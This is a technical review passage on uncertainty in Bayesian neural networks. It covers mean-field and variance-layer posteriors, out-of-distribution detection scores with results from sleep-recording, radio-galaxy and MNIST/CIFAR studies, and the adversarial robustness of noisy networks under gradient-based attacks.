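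In MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, many pixels near the border are black in every image, so with independent priors, the posterior of their weights is the same as the prior. Suppose there are 100 such pixels and their weights have a prior standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption sets all 100 pixels to brightness 1, they add noise with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{100} = 1$ to every activation in the first layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pulls the same weights to zero, so these pixels don't affect the network's predictions.

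Izmailov and colleagues proved that the same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation. Two inputs that are always equal are a simple case. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, as in the earlier example with the loss $50(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2$. With standard normal priors, the standard deviation of the prediction $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is:

| Posterior | At the familiar input (1, 1) | At the unfamiliar input (1, −1) |
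|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.10 | 1.41 |
| Mean-field | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The exact posterior leaves the difference between the two weights as uncertain as it was under the prior. Independent Gaussians can't reproduce this. The mean-field fit is slightly too uncertain at the familiar input and ten times too confident at the unfamiliar one, much like the deep networks of Foong and colleagues.

This overconfidence can protect accuracy. On MNIST digits with added Gaussian noise, Izmailov and colleagues measured 70.6% accuracy with ordinary training, 62.5% with a mean-field posterior and 43.2% with sampling. Black border pixels probably contributed to the mean-field network's loss relative to ordinary training, since independent Gaussians can match the prior for the weights attached to those pixels.

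Two further tests support the explanation. Noise hurt the sampled networks but hardly affected the ordinary one when it was added along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. Noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both similarly. A small training set also leaves many directions without variation, and with 50 training images, sampling reached 53.4% accuracy and ordinary training 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

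To make the sampled networks more robust, Izmailov and colleagues proposed a first-layer prior that has little variance in directions where the training inputs barely vary. It helped, especially with noise, but the sampled networks still did worse than ordinarily trained ones on images with altered contrast.

In a variance layer, a pixel that is always black during training gives its weights no gradient from the data. With a fitted prior, the KL term is zero for every variance, so it gives no gradient either, and the weights' standard deviations stay at their initial values. Suppose the two-pixel images also have ten border pixels that were always black in training, and the initial standard deviation was 0.6. If a corruption lights all ten in a class-B image, the standard deviation of each activation rises from 0.3 to 1.92. With eight units, about 99.9% of the draws then choose class A, because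 the later layers map a larger spread of activations to A. In an ordinary posterior, this noise would tend to make the draws disagree. The same problem can occur deeper in a network if a hidden unit outputs zero for every training example.

### A posterior built around the free directions

*VIKING* (Fadel, Roy and colleagues, 2025) finds the directions in weight space along which small steps leave the training loss unchanged, and uses them to express uncertainty. It fits one standard deviation for these free directions and another for all the rest. In the example with two equal inputs, the free direction raises $w_1$ and lowers $w_2$ by the same amount. A large standard deviation in that direction barely affects predictions at (1, 1) but makes those at (1, −1) uncertain. The posterior correlates all the weights, although it has only two variance parameters.

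Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON on ten points from a sine curve. IVON fitted the points well, but its draws gave little indication of where the data ended. VIKING's draws spread apart near the edge of the data and beyond. They also report that IVON tends to learn nearly the same variance for every weight, as it did in a network trained on CIFAR-10. With equal variances, the noise in a first-layer activation depends only on the overall size of the input.

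Another experiment refined a model that turns random codes into pictures, then compared the uncertainty for ordinary codes with that for codes drawn with twice the usual variance. VIKING's uncertainty clearly separated the two groups, but IVON's didn't.

The comparisons come from VIKING's developers, and the sine curve is a single small example. IVON's noise depends on its effective sample size, so other settings might have made its draws spread more. But rescaling independent noise can't make it large only in the free directions. VIKING needs extra computation at every training step to find these directions.

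### More data and unfamiliar inputs

Even an accurate posterior might be the wrong tool for recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier only learns what separates its own classes. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats. The network's probabilities describe uncertainty about which label to give, but detection requires judging whether the input came from outside the training distribution.

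Li and colleagues argue that measuring epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because this uncertainty shrinks as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited data, the posterior would collapse onto one setting of the weights, and epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including those unlike the training data. They tested the argument on a network trained on ImageNet, retraining only the last layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and used a Laplace approximation for that layer's posterior. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of a single network without weight uncertainty.

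Familiar data don't narrow the posterior everywhere. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) argues that epistemic uncertainty vanishes for familiar inputs if the model can represent the truth, but can remain large for unfamiliar inputs, where the training data impose no constraint. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that more of the usual data generally increases this kind of uncertainty. In the example with two equal inputs, the standard deviation of the exact posterior at (1, −1) stays at 1.41 however many examples of the form (1, 1) the model receives.

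The reply depends on the training inputs never varying in a given direction. Suppose a border pixel isn't perfectly black but varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. In a linear model with a standard normal prior and output noise of variance 1, the pixel's weight has a posterior variance of $1/(1 + 0.0001\,n)$ after $n$ examples. Its posterior standard deviation is 0.71 after 10,000 examples and 0.10 after a million. The model then makes confident predictions for images in which the pixel is fully lit, although the training data contain none, because it assumes that the effect of brightness is linear. Li and colleagues are right in this case, even about the exact posterior.

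The argument is even stronger for mean-field posteriors. With 100 times as many examples of the form (1, 1), the mean-field standard deviation at (1, −1) falls from 0.14 to 0.014, although those examples provide no information about that input. Disagreement between the members of a deep ensemble isn't a reliable measure of epistemic uncertainty either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* finds that this disagreement depends on the training procedure. It can be zero when real epistemic uncertainty remains, or it can merely reflect the size of the random initial weights.

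Posteriors don't always narrow with more data, so epistemic uncertainty need not disappear. In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) studied two-layer ReLU networks whose size grows in proportion to the training set. They gave the first-layer weights a prior consisting of many settings that fit the training data equally well. The spread of the predictions did not shrink as the network and training set grew, and it even increased in their experiments. But their test inputs came from the same distribution as the training inputs, and uncertainty that stays high for familiar inputs doesn't help identify unfamiliar ones.

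Part of the dispute is about the word "epistemic". *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to a finite data set, which more data removes, from uncertainty about whether the model applies to the input, but calls both epistemic. Li and colleagues criticize using the first to measure the second. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) cites their criticism and again finds mutual information the best epistemic measure for this purpose. Ranking the epistemic measures against each other doesn't refute the objection that all of them measure the wrong thing.

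The reply holds only if the posterior stays wide where data are missing and later layers turn that width into disagreement between sampled predictions. A variance layer can meet the first condition by accident, because weights that receive no gradient keep their initial standard deviations. It fails the second when later layers use the spread to identify a class. In the example with ten lit border pixels, adding training images with black borders would change neither the initial standard deviations nor the confident wrong answer.

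## Measured reliability on shifted and unfamiliar data

Researchers test a network's reliability away from its training data in two ways. Shifted data has the same classes as the training data but different inputs, such as recordings from another laboratory, so accuracy and calibration can still be measured. Unfamiliar data belongs to none of the network's classes, so researchers check whether the network is more uncertain about it than about familiar data. Nearly all published results are for ordinary posteriors with informative means. The one experiment of this kind on variance layers measured resistance to deliberate attacks.

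### The detection score

The detection score is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Most papers call it AUROC because it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For example, if three familiar inputs have entropies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.3 and 0.7, the unfamiliar input has the higher entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and a score below 50% means the network is usually more certain about the unfamiliar inputs.

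The detection score depends only on how the network ranks inputs by uncertainty. A network whose uncertainties are all ten times too small can still score 100%, so a high score is not evidence of good calibration. The score also averages over all possible alarm thresholds, whereas a user has to choose one. Some papers therefore also report a miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar inputs that raise no alarm when the threshold is set so that 5% of familiar inputs raise a false alarm. A network with a detection score of 90% can have a miss rate of 50%.

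### Sleep recordings from other laboratories

In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) compared nine approximate Bayesian methods with a single trained network. The models labelled each four-second segment of a rodent's brain and muscle signals as wakefulness, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. The 169 training recordings, each 24 hours long, came from ordinary laboratory mice, as did 36 test recordings. Another 50 recordings came from five outside cohorts: mice with narcolepsy, two groups of ordinary mice from other laboratories, a group of mutant mice, and rats. In four of these cohorts, one of the three input channels also recorded a different kind of brain signal than in training.

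The experiments used two networks, U-Sleep with 870,000 weights and a CNN-GRU with 1.27 million. Mean-field training started from the weights of the single trained network, and its predictions were averaged over 30 weight draws. The deep ensemble had ten members. The table also includes SWAG, which continues training at a higher learning rate, collects 200 weight settings and fits them with a Gaussian that includes some covariances. The detection score uses the entropy averaged over each recording.

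| Network and method | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, outside | Calibration error, familiar | Calibration error, outside | Log probability, outside | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, single | 93.8% | 84.6% | 1.7% | 7.7% | −0.481 | 72% |
| U-Sleep, mean-field | 94.4% | 85.1% | 7.3% | 10.0% | −0.415 | 71% |
| U-Sleep, SWAG | 95.4% | 86.7% | 1.6% | 5.5% | −0.376 | 82% |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 95.4% | 89.0% | 2.1% | 4.7% | −0.299 | 81% |
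| CNN-GRU, single | 94.6% | 86.4% | 1.5% | 7.1% | −0.423 | 75% |
| CNN-GRU, mean-field | 94.7% | 87.4% | 3.8% | 8.2% | −0.390 | 73% |
| CNN-GRU, SWAG | 95.5% | 86.8% | 2.0% | 7.0% | −0.361 | 83% |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 95.1% | 88.0% | 1.4% | 6.6% | −0.347 | 81% |

The mean-field fit was slightly more accurate than the single network on the outside cohorts and gave the right label a higher log probability. But it had the worst calibration error of the four methods in every comparison, and it was no better than the single network at detecting outside recordings. The ensemble improved on the single network on every measure involving outside data. SWAG matched the ensemble's detection score with one training run instead of ten, though it was less accurate on the outside cohorts.

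Sørensen and colleagues report that averaging often reduced the single network's overconfidence but made some methods underconfident, and their average entropies and losses show that the mean-field fit was one of them. If a classifier's probabilities are right, its average log loss equals its average entropy, so an entropy above the loss indicates too little confidence. For U-Sleep on the outside cohorts, the single network was severely overconfident, with an entropy of 0.22 nats and a loss of 0.48. The mean-field fit was underconfident there, with an entropy of 0.50 and a loss of 0.42, and more so on the familiar mice, with an entropy of 0.37 and a loss of 0.21. The mean-field CNN-GRU was also underconfident on the familiar mice, with an entropy of 0.24 and a loss of 0.17, but it was overconfident on the outside cohorts, with an entropy of 0.34 and a loss of 0.39.

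The direction of the error therefore depends on the network as well as the method. *Confidence–Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente, 2026) cites earlier evaluations in which variational networks often became overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The CNN-GRU fits that description, but U-Sleep does not. The prior may partly explain why. Sørensen and colleagues gave the KL term its full weight and chose a prior for U-Sleep with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The weight noise had the same standard deviation at the start of training, so it was about as large as typical weights under the prior.

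They also split the entropy into its two parts and computed a detection score for each:

| Network and method | Total entropy | Average entropy of the draws | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, mean-field | 71% | 73% | 65% |
| CNN-GRU, mean-field | 73% | 74% | 69% |
| U-Sleep, ensemble | 81% | 79% | 80% |
| CNN-GRU, ensemble | 81% | 79% | 83% |

For the mean-field fits, disagreement between draws was the worst of the three signals. It scored lower than average entropy, which is supposed to represent only ambiguity in the data. For the ensembles, all three signals did about equally well. The mean-field scores have 95% intervals of ±4 to 8 percentage points, so the ranking is uncertain for either network alone, although both networks gave the same order.

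Other uses of the uncertainty gave mixed results. When the classifier could skip its most uncertain windows, the error rate, averaged over all possible fractions of windows answered, was 5.4% for the single U-Sleep network, 5.2% for the mean-field fit and 2.7% for the ensemble. The mean-field U-Sleep scored 65% at finding windows with signal artifacts and the ensemble scored 51%, but the mean-field CNN-GRU scored 50%, the same as guessing. Every method, including the single networks, scored between 71% and 77% at finding windows on which two human scorers disagreed.

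Two older sleep classifiers had the best detection scores, 88% and 86%, although their probabilities were far worse than those of any Bayesian method. Their log probabilities on the outside cohorts were −0.676 and −0.863. The detection score depends only on ranking, so a model can score well even when its probabilities are poor.

The cohorts have only 4 to 28 recordings each, and species, equipment and scoring conventions changed together, so the study can't attribute the losses to any one of them. The ensembles' intervals are also too narrow, because Sørensen and colleagues assembled all their ensembles from the same 20 networks. The main result nonetheless agrees with earlier work on images. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and the quality of uncertainty estimates both fall as the shift grows, with deep ensembles among the most robust methods. Izmailov and colleagues showed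 in 2021, using pixelated images, that even Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate sampling method, doesn't guarantee robust predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg treat its samples as the reference for judging methods that need less compute, whose results often differ substantially from those samples.

### Near and far shifts in radio galaxies

Mohan and Scaife (2025) compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with two variational methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*. They trained a small convolutional network to distinguish two types of radio galaxy and averaged 200 draws for each prediction. The uncertainty calibration error measures the gap between the predicted uncertainty and the actual error rate, so lower is better.

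| Method | Test error | Uncertainty calibration error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 4.2% ± 0.5 | 14.8 ± 1.0 | 7 days |
| Bayes by Backprop | 3.9% ± 0.0 | 12.8 ± 6.1 | 40 minutes |
| IVON | 3.1% ± 1.5 | 8.4 ± 4.1 | 25 minutes |

IVON had the best averages, but its ten runs varied enough that its lead over Bayes by Backprop could be due to chance. It clearly trained faster than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, by a factor of about 400.

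Mohan and Scaife used the energy score to detect unfamiliar inputs. This score is usually defined as minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. It is low when at least one logit is large, so unfamiliar inputs should have high energy. They tested it on a far shift, using optical photographs of galaxies that look nothing like the training images. They also tested it on a near shift, using radio images of the same two types of galaxy from another telescope with a different resolution and sensitivity.

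IVON clearly separated the optical galaxies from the familiar ones but couldn't reliably separate the radio galaxies observed with the other telescope. It was the weakest method at detecting this near shift despite having the best calibration. Bayes by Backprop did better, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most reliable despite having the worst calibration. The evidence for detection is a set of histograms from each method's best run, without scores, so it shows how the methods rank but not how much they differ.

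IVON's best setting used an effective sample size ten times the number of training examples, which makes the draws more alike. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bayes by Backprop also needed a narrowed posterior to predict well in Mohan and Scaife's earlier benchmark. They suggest that different optimizers reach different kinds of solutions even when minimizing the same objective.

The difference fits Li and colleagues' point that a classifier learns only the features that separate its classes. An optical image has few of those features, so no class gets strong support, but a radio galaxy seen through a different telescope still has them. In this experiment, images from the other telescope even had lower energies than familiar test images, although unfamiliar images are supposed to have higher energies.

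A network can be right not to flag a near shift. The two galaxy types still apply to the new telescope's images, so a confident prediction may be correct. Failing to flag the shift is a mistake when accuracy falls, as it did in the sleep study, where the single networks lost 8 or 9 percentage points even though the three labels stayed the same.

### Small training sets

Bayesian averaging should matter most when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained LeNet-5 on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits, both in the ordinary way and with Bayes by Backprop. The unfamiliar images showed clothing, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, Japanese characters, and the letters A to I in various fonts. Each Bayesian prediction averaged 500 draws. The detection scores below are averages over the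 four unfamiliar sets.

| Training images | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, Bayesian | Entropy, single | Entropy, Bayesian | Mutual information, Bayesian | Distance, single | Distance, Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 84.2% | 92.6% | 46.8% | 85.8% | 86.7% | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| 1,000 | 88.3% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 91.8% | 90.4% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| 5,000 | 97.0% | 97.9% | 79.4% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 96.4% |

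With 500 digits, the single network's entropy was worse than guessing at telling digits from unfamiliar images. It scored 14.5% on the 50 alphabets, so the network was usually more certain about a foreign character than about a digit. The Bayesian network's entropy scored 99.1% on the same images.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of score. Instead of using probabilities, the distance columns measure how far an image's logits are from those of the nearest training images, and whether it is clearly closer to one class than to the others. With this score, the single network did nearly as well at every size as the Bayesian network did with entropy. The comparison also favoured the Bayesian network because Raina and Schmah tuned its prior, which regularizes the weights, while the single network was trained only to maximize the fit. The 8-point difference in accuracy with 500 digits suggests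 that the single network had overfitted.

The Bayesian distance score was computed from logits already averaged over draws, and this averaging can erase a variance network's signal.

Disagreement performed less well on CIFAR-10, where Raina and Schmah fitted a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet to 5,000 images. Averaged over four unfamiliar datasets, the single network's entropy scored 90.5%, the Bayesian network's total entropy 91.2%, and its mutual information, which measures disagreement, only 68.7%. On pictures of textures, mutual information scored 56.4%, while the total entropy of the same draws scored 96.9%.

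### Disagreement between logits

*Logit Disagreement* (Raina, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same authors, shows how much mutual information can depend on the size of the noise. Raina also fitted a posterior around pretrained weights for CIFAR-10, this time in a ResNet-34 trained on most of the data set. At prediction time, Raina multiplied the standard deviations in the last layer by 100 to make the draws more varied. Mutual information then scored between 89.8% and 94.8% on the same four unfamiliar sets. As with a tuned effective sample size, a good score obtained this way is weak evidence about the posterior.

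Raina's main proposal was to measure disagreement before the softmax. For each draw $s$, take the logit $z_s$ of the predicted class, replace it with a tiny positive number if it is negative, and divide by the sum over all draws to get a share $\eta_s$. The score is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_s \eta_s^2}.$$

$D$ equals $S$ when all $S$ draws have the same logit, and it is close to 1 when one draw has a much larger logit than the others. A low value therefore indicates an unfamiliar input.

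$D$ can reflect differences between draws that mutual information misses. Suppose two draws give the predicted class logits of 10 and 20, and the only other class has a logit of zero. Both draws then give the predicted class a probability above 0.9999, so the twofold difference in logits almost disappears after the softmax and the mutual information is practically zero. The draws' shares are 1/3 and 2/3, which gives $D = 1.8$ instead of the maximum of 2.

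The table shows detection scores and miss rates for four of the eight pairs of data sets.

| Familiar and unfamiliar set | Detection, mutual information | Detection, total entropy | Detection, logits | Missed, mutual information | Missed, total entropy | Missed, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 alphabets | 96.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 18.5% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% | 15.0% | 15.6% | 11.7% |
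| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 94.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% | 33.6% | 21.6% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 53.5% | 50.7% | 44.4% |

CIFAR-100, the near case, was the hardest for every score, and even the best score missed 44% of the CIFAR-100 images. Logit disagreement had a lower miss rate than mutual information on all eight pairs, but its advantage over total entropy was clear only on CIFAR-10.

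Total entropy had a higher detection score than mutual information on seven of the eight pairs, and the difference on the eighth was negligible. Hofman and colleagues found that mutual information is the best epistemic measure for detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it may still do worse than total entropy, which doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Raina points out that total entropy also flags familiar but ambiguous images, which is one reason to keep the two kinds separate, and that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few such images.

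### Variance networks under attack

Neklyudov and colleagues tested how well variance networks resist adversarial attacks, but not how well they detect unfamiliar inputs or stay calibrated on shifted data. No later study appears to have tested variance layers on either. The detection scores above don't show how variance layers would perform, because they all come from posteriors whose means hold the learned information.

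An adversarial attack changes an image slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The iterative fast sign method computes the slope of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel by a fixed step in the direction that helps the attacker, and repeats. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the network should predict.

Neklyudov and colleagues attacked VGG-type networks on CIFAR-10 with up to 200 steps of size 0.5. They compared a variance network with an ordinary network, a dropout network and an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The random networks averaged their predictions over ten draws, and no network had been trained to resist attacks. The attacks succeeded less often against the variance network than against the other three, and least often against an ensemble of separately trained variance networks. The paper plots the success rate against the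 number of steps but gives no percentages, so the size of the advantage is hard to state.

Randomness alone can make such an attack less successful. Suppose the slope for one pixel has the right sign in 60% of the draws. If every step uses a new draw, 80 of the 200 steps go the wrong way on average, and the pixel moves a net 20 units instead of 100. An attacker can counter this by averaging the slopes over several draws before each step. With ten draws and Gaussian noise, the sign is right about 79% of the time, and the pixel moves 58 units. Neklyudov and colleagues state that they averaged predictions over ten draws, but they don't state whether the attack also averaged over draws.

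*Comment on Adv-BNN* (Zimmermann, 2019) raised the same objection about another Bayesian defence. The gradient from a single draw of the weights can be unrepresentative, which makes the attack weaker than it needs to be. On this argument, an accurate test has to average the gradients over many draws.

The dropout network is the best control in the 2019 experiment because it was also random but still did worse. But dropout leaves the weight means in place, so the slopes from different draws tend to agree, while a variance layer redraws the sign and size of every weight. The variance layer's slopes could therefore be much noisier than dropout's, even though its predictions were not.

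Averaging the gradient over weight draws would still give the attacker a usable direction. In the two-pixel example, a unit's activation for a class-A image with first pixel $x_1$ is $b = 3\zeta x_1$, so the slope of the loss with respect to $x_1$ is its slope with respect to $b$ times $3\zeta$. If the later layers respond only to the size of $b$, both factors change sign when $\zeta$ does, so their product keeps its sign and the average doesn't cancel. An attacker who follows this direction and dims the pixel from 1 to 0.1 reduces the width of the distribution of $b$ from 3 to 0.3. The image then has the same activation distribution as one of class B, so more draws at prediction time would not help.

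There is a theoretical case that Bayesian averaging protects networks from adversarial attacks. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that, in the limit of very large networks and plentiful data, the slopes average to zero over the exact posterior, so the attacker has no direction to follow. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022) extends the argument and limits the guarantee to attacks that use gradients. With a variational posterior, protection depends on how good the approximation is. A variance layer fitted by maximum likelihood is far from meeting these conditions, and in the two-pixel example the slopes don't average to zero.

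Later experiments contradicted the broader claim. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) attacked networks trained with several approximate methods and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Fairly simple attacks fooled all of them, and using the networks' uncertainty to detect manipulated images was also unreliable. The researchers also found conceptual and experimental errors in earlier papers that had reported inherent robustness. If accurate samples from the posterior don't protect a network, the 2019 curves are weak evidence that zero-mean weights do.

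*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) also shows how strongly noise affects these measurements by comparing networks without noise, with independent noise and with correlated noise. Of these, independent noise is closest to a variance layer, whose activations are independent of one another for a given image. The table shows accuracy on attacked or distorted images. PGD is a repeated gradient attack like the one above. The Square attack tries random changes without using gradients and keeps those that help the attack.

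| Change to the images | No noise | Independent noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attack | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| Square attack | 6% | 71% | 75% |
| Rotation | 28% | 31% | 63% |
| Partial obstruction | 46% | 48% | 78% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 59% | 70% | 82% |

Independent noise raised accuracy under the Square attack by 65 percentage points, but by only 2 or 3 points on rotated or partly hidden images. The Square attack tries changes to an image and keeps those that seem to help, so noise in the network's output can cause it to keep some that don't. Rotating or hiding part of an image doesn't depend on the network's output, so noise can't interfere in this way. The difference is consistent with much of the benefit coming from misleading the attack, though noise may also give real protection that is limited to small changes. Correlated noise helped with both the attack and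 the rotated or partly hidden images, but a layer of independent zero-mean weights can't produce correlated noise for a given input.
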